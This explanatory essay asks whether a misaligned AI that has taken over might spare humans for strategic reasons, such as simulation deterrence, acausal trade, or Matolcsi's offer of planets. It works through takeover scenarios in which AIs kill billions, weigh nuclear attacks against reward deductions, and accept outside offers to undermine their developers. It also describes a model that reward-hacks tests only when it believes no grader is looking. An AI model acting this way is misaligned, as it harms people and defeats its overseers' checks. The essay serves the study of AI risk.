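# What would be left of humanity if a misaligned AI spared it only for strategic reasons

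## Why a misaligned AI might spare humans without caring about them

A misaligned AI has goals other than those its makers, or humanity at large, wanted it to have. People who study such systems worry about a takeover, in which misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over the world, and many of them expect that humanity would not survive it. A smaller body of writing, most of it on mailing lists, blogs and forums, is about the possibility of strategic sparing, in which an AI with no concern for humans leaves them in existence because it expects to gain something or avoid a loss by doing so. Since the AI would already hold everything on Earth, its reward would have to come from elsewhere: from whoever runs our world as a simulation (if anyone does), from a distant civilisation, or from aliens that the AI meets later. A payer is any such outside party whose expected reward gives the AI its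 reason to spare humans.

### Death as a by-product

According to the usual argument, an AI that is merely indifferent to humans would still kill everyone. The stock example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Making paperclips takes matter and energy, which humans are made of and need to live. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI is likely to be fatal, wrote in an often-repeated line that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but has another use for your atoms.

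Nearly all the energy in the solar system comes from the Sun. An AI that encloses the Sun in collectors, or takes it apart, would leave the Earth dark and freeze the biosphere as a side effect. The AI could also use the biosphere as fuel. Burning all the living matter on a square metre of land would release, very roughly, as much energy as that land receives from ten days of sunshine. Because the AI can take both this energy and the Sun's, the biosphere is worth taking whenever it yields more energy than collecting it uses. This answers the common objection that the biosphere's energy is so trivial next to the Sun's that a superintelligence would hardly bother with it. Early energy is especially valuable because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach while the AI is still building its probes.

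Humans are also a risk to a misaligned AI because, after building one superintelligence, they may build another that could be a real competitor. Removing them may well be easier than protecting everything the AI owns from whatever they build next.

Usefulness doesn't protect anyone for long either. Humans keep cows because they cannot yet turn the same atoms into something they like better. The number of horses fell steeply after cars arrived, and many of those that remain are alive because some people enjoy having them around, which is a kind of care that the default argument assumes the AI lacks.

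A misaligned AI might spare humans for strategic reasons because it would give up very little by leaving them alone. The Earth is one planet, while the reachable resources (all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from here could ever collect) include a vast number of galaxies. An indifferent AI would kill everyone for a tiny gain, but because the gain is so small, a tiny expected reward for sparing them could stop it.

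### Who might pay

Humans alive today are poorly placed to reward an AI for sparing them. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers a young AI that offers humanity a large share of the universe in return for the chance to grow. Nobody can read the young AI's mind well enough to tell whether the offer is sincere, and nobody can punish it for breaking its word once it is superintelligent. The supplement compares humanity to a customer who can't tell working cars from broken ones, and the AI to a dealer who notices this and brings out the broken ones.

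Agents can cooperate more easily if they can inspect each other. MIRI's researchers designed a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. They proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even when their source code differs. Humans cannot inspect an AI this way, so any reward for sparing humans would have to come from someone better able to find out what the AI does.

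A misaligned AI might spare humans because it suspects that it is in a simulation and that whoever runs the simulation will reward it for sparing them. Restraint for this reason is called simulation deterrence. Suppose a rich future civilisation creates a thousand detailed copies of a world like ours, in each of which an AI takes over. If the AI in a copy leaves the people alone, the civilisation gives it resources in the real world. An AI that has just seized power cannot tell whether it is in a copy or the original, so it may leave people alone in either case.

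Acausal trade is a bargain between parties who cannot communicate, each acting on its prediction of what the other does. For example, humans in one world who have solved alignment, the problem of giving AIs the goals their makers intend, might fill a few planets with paperclips because they predict that a paperclip-making AI in another world is sparing its own humans and expects this in return. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, regards this as basically the same deal as the simulator's test and finds the simulation version easier to think about. The one practical difference is that the trade can work on an AI that is certain it is not in a simulation, as long as it values paperclips it will never see.

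A misaligned AI might store scans of human brains to sell to aliens. It could expand for a billion years, then meet a civilisation that pities extinct species and would buy the scans. This would be ordinary trade, requiring no unusual decision theory. The AI would only have to think such a buyer likely enough to justify the storage.

### From Rolf Nelson to the present debate

The earliest proposal that Matolcsi knows of is a message that Rolf Nelson sent in 2007 to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Nelson imagined a rogue AI in 2040 whose only goal is to work out some calculation to 400 decimal places, and which is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware to do it. He proposed to deter it with a public promise, made in 2007. If a friendly AI arrives instead, Nelson will ask it, around 2050, to build a copy of the rogue with the same beliefs and observations that the original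 would have had. If the copy moves to destroy mankind, he will shut it down before it finishes the calculation. If it spares mankind, he will let it finish by harmless means. A real rogue that has read the internet would know of the promise and could not be sure that it was not the copy.

In 2007, Nelson worked out a small model on his blog. Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI. Suppose Alice would succeed, while Bob would mistakenly build an AI that seizes the world to secure its own reward signal. Nobody knows which of them would succeed, so a coin toss decides who builds. Before the toss, Alice announces that her friendly AI would construct a copy of Bob's AI, feed it the observations it would have had if Bob had won, and cut off its reward unless it left people reasonable autonomy. Bob's AI therefore sees the same things whoever wins, and must act the same way in both cases.

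Nelson sets the value of a ruthless takeover at 1 if the AI is in the real world and 0 if it is in Alice's simulation. Restraint, which he calls the "Grudgingly Friendly Outcome", is worth 0.999 either way. If the AI gives probability p to being the simulated copy, ruthlessness is worth 1 − p on average, so restraint is better whenever p is greater than 0.001. The agent in the model judges hypotheses by the length of the shortest program that would produce its observations, and each extra bit halves the probability. Since 0.001 is about 2⁻¹⁰, the AI will still choose restraint if the program for "I am the copy" is up to about ten bits longer than the one for "I am the original".

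The result depends on what the AI values. This one cares about its own reward signal, which a simulator controls completely. An AI that wants real paperclips gains nothing from simulated ones, so a simulator would have to offer it metal outside the simulation. Nelson's blog also lists ways the scheme could fail. For instance, the AI may destroy the world before considering whether that world is real, or its builders may have given it a fixed belief that it is. Nelson thought the chance of success was small but not negligible. He admitted that neither he nor his readers would ever accept such reasoning about their own lives, but asked whether an AI might. In 2004, the philosopher Adam Elga had considered the same puzzle with a human villain, Dr. Evil, in place of the AI. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should let himself be deterred, but was "not entirely comfortable" with the conclusion.

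Nick Bostrom briefly described the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) as "anthropic capture". An AI that takes seriously the chance that it is in a simulation may start to act on its guesses about what the simulators want. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* addressed the AI directly, telling it that its benevolence is probably being tested inside simulations nested to an unknown depth. The present debate began in 2022, when Soares argued that neither decision theory nor simulation arguments would save anyone. Matolcsi replied in a 2024 essay that assigns a value in planets to each kind of good behaviour.

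### Payments and threats

In this debate, a threat is a commitment to make another agent worse off unless it complies, even though carrying it out would also leave the threatener worse off. A payment makes the other agent better off if it complies and otherwise leaves it as it was. The distinction matters because Soares and others think a capable agent would accept payments and ignore threats.

The argument against giving in to threats concerns policies over many encounters. Carrying out a threat leaves the threatener worse off, so threatening is only worthwhile against agents who give in. Others gain nothing by threatening an agent that predictably never does. An agent that gives in whenever resistance looks too harmful invites everyone who can predict it to make resistance look harmful. Soares argues that if humans are stubborn enough to carry out their threat regardless, the AI has no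 reason to change course, because the threat doesn't depend on what it does. He adds that a superintelligence would in any case suspect other agents of making themselves stubborn on purpose. He holds this as a strong guess. The decision theory behind it is unfinished, and he concedes that giving in could be the better policy in a world with a different mix of agents. Payments raise none of these difficulties, because an agent known to respond to them attracts more of them.

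Actual proposals are harder to classify as threats or offers than the definitions suggest, because the answer depends on the baseline. Nelson wrote of punishing the rogue's copy by switching it off. Yet if the copy would never have existed without the test, an AI that cares only about the calculation loses nothing from the copy's existence, so switching it off is closer to withholding a reward. Running huge numbers of copies of an AI that cares about its own experience, all at zero reward, would leave that AI worse off than if nobody had thought of doing so, and Soares treats this plan as a plain threat. Matolcsi agrees, chiefly on moral grounds, and designs his own offer so that an AI that fails the test can still expect a server to run on.

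### Whether anyone would pay for kindness to humans

Soares's doubts about whether anyone would reward an AI for sparing humans are harder to answer. Even if the AI might be in a simulation, the simulators could as easily reward it for being good at pursuing its own goals, or for filling the universe with molecular corkscrews, as for being kind to humans. It seems to him that people believe the simulators want mercy because they want things to turn out well. Generous distant civilisations have an enormous number of other uses for their resources, and helping humans takes a lot of resources in a world that a paperclip maker already controls. It makes more sense for them to help where a friendly AI is in charge.

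Matolcsi replies that the AI can consider who would want to simulate Earth on the brink of superintelligence. The descendants of the people who lived through this period would be more likely to reconstruct it in detail than an arbitrary being would. Those descendants could be misaligned AIs, but a human-friendly civilisation would have at least as good a reason to look back. So he argues that the probability the AI assigns to its simulators being friendly to humans should be at least as high as the probability that humans, rather than an AI, end up in control of the universe.

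This answers the corkscrew objection fairly well. Rewards for arbitrary acts have no special connection to this moment in history, and they should largely cancel out across all conceivable simulators. A narrower worry remains, because misaligned AIs that won may also simulate their own beginnings and reward something quite different, such as speed. The AI's choice depends on how the rewards it expects for sparing humans compare with those it expects for acts that rule out sparing them, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

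Soares has also questioned how many worlds contain a friendly civilisation able to make such a trade. In exchanges quoted by Matolcsi, he distinguishes a 20% chance of success from success in 20% of the worlds that branch off from the present one under quantum mechanics. (If a coin has already landed under a cup, someone who hasn't looked should give heads a probability of one half, but there is no second world in which it landed the other way.) Humanity's outcome may already be nearly certain in the same way. If success required 75 even-odds quantum coincidences, the successful worlds would have a weight of about 2 to the power of −75, or roughly 3 in 10 to the power of 23, and the survivors could hardly secure one star for the losers even by giving up everything they owned. Matolcsi does not believe the odds are anywhere near that low, and sees no reason to count branches from today rather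 than from two hundred years ago. The argument does not require the civilisations offering the trade to share our recent past.

The survivors must also know what to offer the AI. Its goal might be to make paperclips or gold obelisks, and a civilisation that has never encountered it has to guess. The simulation version has a clear advantage over acausal trade here, because simulators can observe the AI directly and find out its goal.

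It is also unclear whether the survivors would choose to give up any planets. Soares guesses that one large flourishing universe is worth more than two small ones, in which case the survivors would do better to keep their planets. Matolcsi answers that many people clearly would give up a few planets to keep the inhabitants of another Earth from dying, and that he intends to do so himself if he lives to see a future in which individuals control resources on that scale.

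### AIs that seek reward

The paperclip maximiser is a simplification, and much recent work concerns AIs that pursue reward itself, the signal that developers use to shape a model's behaviour in training. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking. A reward-hacking model takes actions that score well but that its designers did not intend. A reward-seeking model reasons about what would score well and does it, which may be exactly what the designers wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how far a model does this.

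In *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (February 2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, asks whether such an AI would respond to incentives from someone far away in space or time. These include rewards promised for long afterwards and large numbers of simulated copies of the AI that are rewarded for behaving differently. Nelson discusses the same tools, but in Mallen's post a hostile nation could use them. Developers have fairly tight control over the rewards they give, but they cannot stop others from making competing offers. A model open to such offers might undermine its developers even if its training went as planned, and Mallen thinks this is probably bad for them on balance. He also gives a reason to doubt that the offers would work. The pressures that shaped the AI's thinking were all local, so distant incentives might influence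 it only where immediate ones are weak.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes such AIs as often very easy to satisfy, which suggests that a modest offer could persuade them to spare humans. But it warns that other misaligned AIs, or people trying to take power, could win them over just as easily. A Redwood Research post of March 2026 adds that reward-seekers will probably follow causal decision theory, the view that an agent should weigh only what its own act brings about. They would then break non-binding commitments and betray copies of themselves. Such an AI would have no reason to engage in acausal trade, since nothing it does causes the distant party to keep its side of the deal. It could still respond to a simulator's test, because if it is inside the simulation, its behaviour does cause the reward.

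### Sparing without care

Some writers hope that a misaligned AI would care about humans slightly, just enough to leave them a planet. From outside, this might look identical to strategic sparing. The difference is whether the AI would go on sparing humans if it no longer expected a reward. Suppose it became certain that nobody was simulating it, that no distant civilisation would reward it for sparing humans, and that no aliens were within reach. An AI that cared slightly would still spare them, because doing so would take almost none of its resources, while an AI that didn't care would again weigh what it could gain by using the biosphere and the Sun for other purposes.

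The AI may, however, have bound itself to spare people before the reward disappears. Matolcsi's offer requires a young AI to change its own code so that it can never harm the humans, and to do so before it is clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. Such an AI continues to spare people after the reward is gone. But it wrote the rule to satisfy whoever was offering the reward, and it has no motive to add anything the rule leaves out.

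Meinke gives a small-scale example of this. A model sees that it could cheat on a programming task by writing the expected test results straight into its code. It reasons that a grader would probably catch this, so it does the work honestly. It behaves as its designers intended only while it believes there is a grader, and only where it thinks the grader looks. If an AI spared humans for strategic reasons, their survival would depend on its beliefs in the same way. Whoever rewards the AI can reward only what they can check, and an indifferent AI will look for whatever passes the check using the fewest resources. That might be a living planet or much less. So for each possible arrangement, we need to ask what an AI would preserve if it wanted only the reward.

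## Matolcsi's offer to an AI that leaves humans free on Earth

An AI that enclosed the Sun could keep the Earth lit by giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that the small size of this loss doesn't give the AI a reason to accept it. A billionaire with $170 billion doesn't send you $77.18, the same fraction of the fortune, just because you ask. So someone has to offer the AI something in return. The most generous detailed offer is Matolcsi's, in which humans in luckier worlds would compensate the AI for leaving people alive and free on Earth.

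### How the test would work

Matolcsi supposes that humans somewhere build an aligned superintelligence and settle a large part of the universe. They use a small fraction of their resources to simulate societies that are about to build advanced AI. Each simulation has to fool an AI that is just clever enough to take over its world and hasn't yet had time to build anything cleverer. If software simulations weren't convincing enough, the simulators could let life evolve on real planets under a sky of fake stars and watch it with tiny robots.

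When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch what it does next. They want it to stop anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leave people unharmed. They then want it to rewrite its own code so that it and its successors will never harm the humans and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must finish this before making itself much smarter or better informed. The AI may still intervene, but only as far as necessary to keep humanity from wiping itself out with new technology.

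The simulators use their own superintelligent AIs to check whether the rewritten code will hold. If it will, they reveal themselves and give the AI ten planets in the real universe, which it can use however it likes as long as it doesn't torture anyone. An AI that harms people or starts investigating whether its world is real can expect at best a server to run on.

An AI on the real Earth that decides to pass the same test leaves the people alive, although nobody is there to give it any planets.

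A convincing simulation of a failing Earth contains billions of people, and the AI may kill many of them. Matolcsi would prefer these people to be replicas that behave like humans but feel nothing, or characters played by willing actors from outside. If the AI would notice the difference, he would give everyone in the simulation an afterlife good enough that they end up glad to have existed. The AI itself can't be an unfeeling replica, because if simulators only tested AIs without feelings, an AI with feelings would know it was in the real world.

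### Why the AI has to bind itself before it knows

Suppose the AI thinks its world is equally likely to be real or simulated, and values the Earth at one planet and the reward at ten. If it commits to leaving humans free on Earth without knowing which world it is in, it gains 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 planets on average. If it could check first, it would commit only in the simulation and gain 5 on average, so it would prefer to check, and humans on the real Earth would get nothing from the arrangement. To prevent this, the simulators give no reward to an AI that checks, which reduces the value of checking to 0 while committing without checking is still worth 4.5.

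Matolcsi's offer forbids the AI from trying to find out whether it is in a simulation, and he counts several actions as trying. The AI may not build successors clever enough to see through the simulators' deception, start colonising space on a scale that would force the simulators to model a much larger world, or run computations that it expects to use a ruinous amount of the simulators' resources. He also rules out creating a being that can never be glad of its own existence, which an AI might try because it believes that decent simulators would step in to stop it.

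Once the AI has bound itself, it may colonise as much as it wants. As its territory grows, it will become more confident that its world is real, since few simulators would bother to build so much. Its rule will still hold. Rewriting its own goals this reliably is a hard problem for the AI, much like the alignment problem that its makers failed to solve. Matolcsi allows it as much time as it needs, and thinks a sensible AI would want to solve the problem anyway before building successors more capable than itself.

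Matolcsi's offer does not cheat the AI on average, provided that enough simulators exist and that they hand over the planets they promise. The AI has to judge both conditions by reasoning alone, because the offer lapses if it runs experiments to check them. That restriction makes the offer look like a swindle. A commenter who writes as Ape in the coat compares Matolcsi to someone who tosses a coin, looks at it, and then proposes a bet on heads. But the simulators, who do know how the coin landed, lose ten planets whenever the AI accepts. The people on the real Earth gain, and they cannot tell whether their world is real either. In the same discussion, Soares objects to a related scheme, in which civilisations insure one another before they learn how competent they are, because it resembles a contract that is void if you read the fine print.

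### What each outcome would earn

The simulators have to decide how much to reward an AI that does only part of what they want. Matolcsi gives the rewards he would offer, and expects the actual simulators to follow similar principles.

| What the AI does | What Matolcsi would pay |
|---|---|
| Leaves humans alone on Earth | 10 planets, less a deduction in proportion to the number it kills in the takeover |
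| Permanently leaves some human population alive and free | 2 planets |
| Kills everyone physically but runs their uploads in a virtual world | 2 planets, if the uploads have experiences like those of physical people |
| Improves the Earth as well as leaving humans alone | 10 more planets |

The improvements must be ones that Matolcsi would approve of in the future and that the inhabitants don't really object to. His examples are ending animal suffering in a way that doesn't bother people much, and running a pleasant simulated afterlife for those who consent to it. He would judge improvements conservatively and largely defer to what people in 2024 would have wanted.

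An AI that cares only about the payment will notice where further harm stops reducing it. If the deduction for deaths is linear, killing 80% of humanity cuts the AI's payment from ten planets to two. It would also earn two for leaving a far smaller population, so past that point it loses nothing by killing more people, as long as some remain alive and free. Payers could fix this by lowering the minimum payment, but they would have to anticipate this gap and any similar ones in the prices they set.

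### When an AI would accept

Let p be the probability the AI gives to being in a simulation whose makers will pay. Suppose also that it values resources linearly, so that twice as many are twice as good. It should accept if

p × payment > (1 − p) × cost,

where the cost is what it gives up by sparing humans if its world is real. If the cost is one planet and the payment is ten, it accepts when p is above 1/11, or about 9%.

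By sparing the Earth, the AI may lose much more than one planet, because doing so could slow its expansion. The fastest way to reach other galaxies might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for probes, which would probably make it uninhabitable. Meanwhile, galaxies are passing out of reach as space expands. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) gives the present radius of the "affectable universe", the region we can still influence, as 16.5 billion light years. Launching a probe a year later at nearly the speed of light reduces how far it can ever get by about one light year, measured by where the galaxies are now. A sphere's volume shrinks proportionally three times as fast as its radius, so the yearly loss is about 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or one in 5.5 billion. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, rounds this to one part in five billion. Matolcsi, citing Ord,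 puts the loss at three galaxies a year.

The Milky Way has about 100 billion stars, according to the cosmology primer *MM #2*. Counting just one planet for each star, and ignoring the stars themselves, three galaxies of this size hold 300 billion planets. The AI would then accept ten planets only if

p × 10 > (1 − p) × 300,000,000,000,

which means odds of more than 30 billion to one that it is in a simulation. If a year's delay is the real cost, the offer of ten planets is hopeless.

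Matolcsi says that ten is a made-up number and gives two ways around the problem. The delay might cost the AI very little. It would be wise to think for some time before sending out probes that it could lose control of, and it could build its first factories on Mars. Alternatively, the simulators could pay more. He puts the cost of a year at no more than one hundred-millionth of reachable resources. This is larger than Ord's figure because it allows for aliens who are expanding towards us and would take the space first. He assumes that the nearest are at least 100 million light years away, since if such civilisations were any more common, one of them would already have taken the Earth. Against this cost he sets a payment of one ten-millionth:

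p × 1/10,000,000 > (1 − p) × 1/100,000,000.

The AI is again offered ten times what it would give up, so the threshold is again about 9%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also thinks in terms of fractions of everything reachable rather than a few planets.

The threshold depends heavily on the estimate of delay. If aliens surrounded us at 100 million light years, the loss would be closer to three parts in a hundred million, again because volume shrinks faster than radius, and the threshold would be 23%. If sparing humans delayed the AI by ten years instead of one, the threshold would be 50% on Matolcsi's figures. The amount offered is also no longer small in absolute terms. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, and a ten-millionth of these is 200 trillion.

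The AI also has to consider the other rewards on the list. Suppose the simulators scale them all up, so that leaving humans alone earns one ten-millionth and running their uploads earns a fifth of that. If running the uploads takes almost no resources and causes no delay, the AI will compare the extra reward for sparing living humans, eight parts in a hundred million, with the one part in a hundred million it would give up to do so. It will spare them only if p is above 1/9, or about 11%. At 10% it would kill everyone and run the uploads, even though leaving people alone would also have been worthwhile.

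### How likely the AI should think a simulation is

In Matolcsi's example, humans align AI in half of all worlds, and in each of those worlds they simulate two takeovers. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so a young AI that knows only this should assign a 2/3 probability to being in a simulation.

In general, if humans succeed with probability w and simulate N takeovers each time they do, then p = wN / (wN + 1 − w). Putting this into the acceptance rule gives

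w × N × payment > (1 − w) × cost.

N × payment is the total that a successful civilisation gives out. An AI that values resources linearly doesn't care whether a thousand copies each get a little or one copy gets a lot, so Soares says that the number of simulations makes no difference to the argument. Matolcsi agrees that this is true for an ideal reasoner. He would still run many simulations, because the first AI to take over may reason less ideally and be more influenced by the thought that it is probably in one.

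The formula also gives the share of their resources that successful humans would have to hand over. If leaving humans free on Earth takes one hundred-millionth of the AI's resources, a total share of one ten-millionth is enough if humans succeed in at least 9% of worlds. The share rises to about 1% if they succeed in one world in a million, and to everything they own if they succeed in one in a hundred million. Matolcsi also suggests simulating humans who are less competent than we are, or a world in which the AI can conquer far less. An AI that sees its makers blundering might then suspect that better-organised humans exist outside the simulation.

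Soares objected to the whole calculation on the technical ground that the simulators cannot know exactly which AIs arose in the failed worlds. They have to invent plausible ones, and the number of plausible AIs is enormous, so a real AI might conclude that simulators would almost never have simulated an AI like itself. Matolcsi replied that the AI has the same difficulty. It observes countless arbitrary facts about its world, such as the strength of gravity or the name of its creator, and cannot tell which of them mark a world as real. These facts are equally surprising whether the world is real or simulated, so they should not change the AI's estimate of which it is in.

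The two men tried to settle this with a $100 bet, but Soares conceded the point while they were working out the terms. He changed his mind partly because simulators could wait until a real alien species was about to launch a misaligned AI, and test that AI. He added that they would then hardly need to hide, because they could buy the aliens from the AI. He thinks we should picture that kind of sale when guessing who would buy humans and what for.

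All this assumes that the AI will weigh the offer at all. Matolcsi points out that some people are very shrewd in politics and deception but would never take an argument about simulations seriously. An AI like this might take over the world and ignore his offer.

### AIs that want less, or something worse

An AI might care only about its own survival, its reward signal, or some large but finite task. Such an AI would gain little from one more planet but would badly want to avoid being switched off. Matolcsi thinks that simulators could therefore get far more from it than a single planet. They would ask it to build a successor aligned with humanity, with a rule protecting the original AI, and to hand over power in return for guaranteed survival. They would give it a 50% chance of survival if it left humans free on Earth but kept power, and at most 25% if it harmed people needlessly.

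Suppose handing over power in the real world would add one percentage point to the AI's risk of being destroyed, while handing it over in a simulation would raise its chance of survival from 50% to 100%. If p is the probability that the AI is in a simulation, it should hand over power whenever 0.5p is greater than 0.01 × (1 − p), or when p exceeds about 2%. But as Greenblatt and others pointed out, humans would have to offer more than everyone else who can simulate such an AI. Matolcsi came to agree that this larger bargain would probably fail, though he sees some chance that humans are the first simulators the AI thinks of.

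Other AIs might want something that no decent person would agree to give them. An AI trained on human writing may have strong preferences about what happens to people or animals, so it could use its ten planets for cruelty. Matolcsi would try to find a substitute. For example, an AI that loves hunting foxes might accept thirty planets instead of ten on the condition that it hunt only robot foxes that feel nothing. With some AIs no such compromise would exist, and they would have no reason to spare the Earth.

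### Whether humans can say what they want

Soares argues that even a willing AI couldn't give humans what they want, because humans don't know how to specify it. Even if they wanted only diamonds, the word "diamond" and a sentence about carbon atoms would leave the AI many details to fill in, and what humans really want is much harder to describe. Labelled examples of good and bad outcomes don't solve the problem, because people will have mislabelled some bad outcomes that looked good, and the AI may learn to produce whatever people would label as good. Soares concludes that anyone who could state the terms precisely, and check that the AI had adopted them, could probably build an aligned AI and do without the bargain.

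Matolcsi replies that humans don't have to specify anything. During training, the AI learned to predict which actions people would approve of, and now it has to predict which actions the simulators would reward. This is harder because it has never met them, but it can make reasonable guesses. He asks only that people stay alive, not that they get the best possible future. He wants as little interference as will keep them from extinction, so that the next generation can grow up, have children and keep trying to improve the Earth.

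This is a good answer for the main item on the list. An AI doesn't need a complete theory of human values to know that the simulators would object to its killing everyone. The simulators are also better judges than the people who rate AI outputs today. They can see everything in the simulated world and have superintelligent help, so they should less often mistake an outcome that only looks good for one that is good.

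The offer is a weaker answer where its terms are vague. The young AI has to write a rule for a billion years when it knows less than it ever will again. It must decide what counts as harm and as freedom, and whether people who have altered their own genes beyond recognition are still the humans it promised to protect. Whoever runs the simulation can reject a rule that gets this wrong, but nobody checks the rule on the real Earth, so people there have to live with the AI's guess.

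### Whether later humans would pay

The offer also depends on what humans will do after they have won. Matolcsi worries that he himself may not want to keep his promise. Today he is afraid that an AI will kill everyone he loves, so ten planets seem little to give up to prevent it. A million years after a happy ending, with his friends safe, giving up ten planets to save one in another world may look like a bad deal. He wanted to commit himself now so that he could not back out later.

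Wei Dai, who first proposed one of the decision theories used in this debate, replied that nothing we do today could bind those future people. He said that if a child vowed to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, the adult would ignore the vow. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well keep it if it took only one hundred-millionth of the fortune.

Dai doubted that the comparison would carry over. For us, each extra dollar matters less the more we have, so a tiny fraction of a fortune is easy to give away. Future people who spend their resources directly on what they value may find the last galaxy worth as much as the first. Losing one hundred-millionth of their resources would then matter much more to them than it does to us. The problem is worse for Matolcsi because his offer is so large. It is easy to imagine people giving up ten planets out of sentiment, but if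 the AI would lose a lot by delaying, he has to ask them for something like 200 trillion stars.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised a different doubt: survivors who want more inhabited Earths can build or simulate some in their own universe without offering an AI anything in return. That would satisfy someone who cares only about how many people flourish, but not Matolcsi, who wants the particular people on the doomed Earth not to be killed.

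The offer does not need everyone's support. Matolcsi calculates that if the universe were divided equally among the eight billion people now living, the shares of 80 people would cover a loss of one hundred-millionth of it. Offering the AI ten times as much would take the shares of 800 people. It is easy to believe that 800 would volunteer if individuals controlled their own shares. If humanity made such decisions collectively, they would have to persuade the rest.

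The AI doesn't need to be certain of payment either. In the comments, Turchin suggests that a young AI would put the chance of payment at about one half and would still accept. In the formula above, a chance of one half has the same effect as halving the payment, so the simulators could make up for it by promising twice as much. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research advised against any firm promise, because bargains of this kind could expose people to blackmail that nobody yet understands. Matolcsi then softened his promise, saying he will still support the plan with a significant part of his resources unless some unforeseen reason against it comes up. A careful AI would treat this as evidence that people like him exist, but not as a binding commitment.

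### A year or a billion years

Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter on the essay, doubts that simulations can improve humanity's bargaining position at all. If Alice and Bob both want a chocolate pie, and Alice would almost certainly win a fight over it, they may agree to give Bob a thin slice based on his small chance of winning. Bob can't enlarge it by promising to simulate Alice many times if he wins, because Alice can make the same kind of promise with far more resources. An AI that had conquered the universe could use a small part of its resources to simulate its own early life with nobody punishing it for killing humans. Its younger self would then have less reason to expect a test. Bushnaq suggests that humanity's share might be enough for a year of survival, but not a billion years.

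Matolcsi answers that the AI would have to outbid humans for the Earth, not just run simulations. Humans have a special attachment to the Earth that an AI with linear values lacks.

The timing of the AI's losses also counts against Bushnaq's figure. Nearly all of the loss comes at the beginning, when the AI holds back from turning the Earth into a factory. At Ord's rate, one year's delay loses it about two ten-billionths of what it could reach. After that, its industry is running elsewhere. Even if it leaves the whole Sun alone for the next billion years, it gives up one star out of 2 × 10²¹, about 400 billion times less than it lost in the first year. A bargain that makes up for the first year would therefore make up for nearly all the rest, unless guarding against human inventions took a large and lasting share of the AI's resources. Bushnaq's argument is more worrying if humanity's slice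 is too small to make up for even that year. The AI would then have no reason to wait, and would look for an option on the list that lets it give up less, such as the uploads.

### What the AI would still take

An AI can accept the offer and still kill billions of people during its takeover, because it binds itself only afterward. It may be racing to finish the takeover before humans or a rival AI can stop it. Matolcsi expects that it would avoid pointless killing, such as bombing Papua New Guinea for no reason, since each death reduces its reward. But the offer would not stop it from launching a nuclear attack on the United States if that made victory more likely.

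The deduction for killing people would be tiny compared with what an AI could gain by attacking. Suppose the full payment is one ten-millionth of reachable resources, and an attack would kill one person in twenty, about 400 million people. The deduction would be five billionths of reachable resources. An AI that thinks there is a 50% chance that its world is real would attack if doing so raised its chance of winning that world by more than five in a billion. Matolcsi quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who gives an AI takeover a roughly 50% chance of killing billions, and agrees that a takeover should be strongly avoided.

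The survivors would be free in most of the ways people are free now. They could raise families, argue about politics and change how they live. But the AI would have to prevent them from building a rival AI or any other technology that might destroy them. To do this for a billion years, it would have to know what goes on in every laboratory that could produce such technology and remain stronger than any human group. It alone would decide which inventions were too dangerous and how much interference was necessary. People could not vote to change the rule, and on the real Earth there would be no simulators to appeal to.

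In the world where alignment has failed, humans would keep the Earth, but the AI could take everything else, starting with the other planets of the solar system. Matolcsi has some sympathy with the view that the value of the future grows in proportion to the resources people can use, and on that view he calls this loss a huge tragedy. Someone who simply adds up welfare across all worlds would judge his offer slightly worse than making no offer, because humans who succeeded at alignment give up ten planets or more so that others can keep one. He makes it anyway because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed.

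## Shelters and reservations on an Earth put to other uses

An AI that would give up too much by leaving the Earth to humans could still keep them alive in a reservation, a bounded habitat outside which it uses the Earth or the solar system for its own purposes. It could boil the oceans and strip the land for fuel and building material while humans live in sealed shelters with their own air, water and food. Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, thinks this could happen if the AI has only a very slight reason to keep humans alive. That reason might be too weak for the AI to save the biosphere but strong enough for it to provide shelters.

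In the comments under his essay, Greenblatt sketches how the AI might shelter people. It expands its industry at full speed until it can build shelters, then gathers people into them, pausing the expansion where environmental damage would otherwise kill them on the way. Once they are inside, it finishes the expansion. It may improve the shelters later, as it gets richer.

### What sheltered people would use

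Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would sustain everyone. The sunlight reaching the Earth is about 170 million gigawatts, some 200,000 times as much. Crops turn only about a hundredth of the light they receive into food, so a sheltered population would need perhaps a hundred times Yudkowsky's figure. That is still a tiny fraction of the sunlight an AI would give up by leaving the whole planet in daylight.

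Housing would not take much material either. Turchin has suggested a space station in which each person gets an apartment, and estimates that it would take about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, or one billionth of the Earth's volume. That is a generous 125 cubic metres of solid material for each of eight billion people. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay assumes that a person needs 100 times their own weight in equipment and supplies, or about eight tonnes, to be minimally comfortable. On that assumption, all of humanity would need roughly a hundred-billionth of the Earth's mass.

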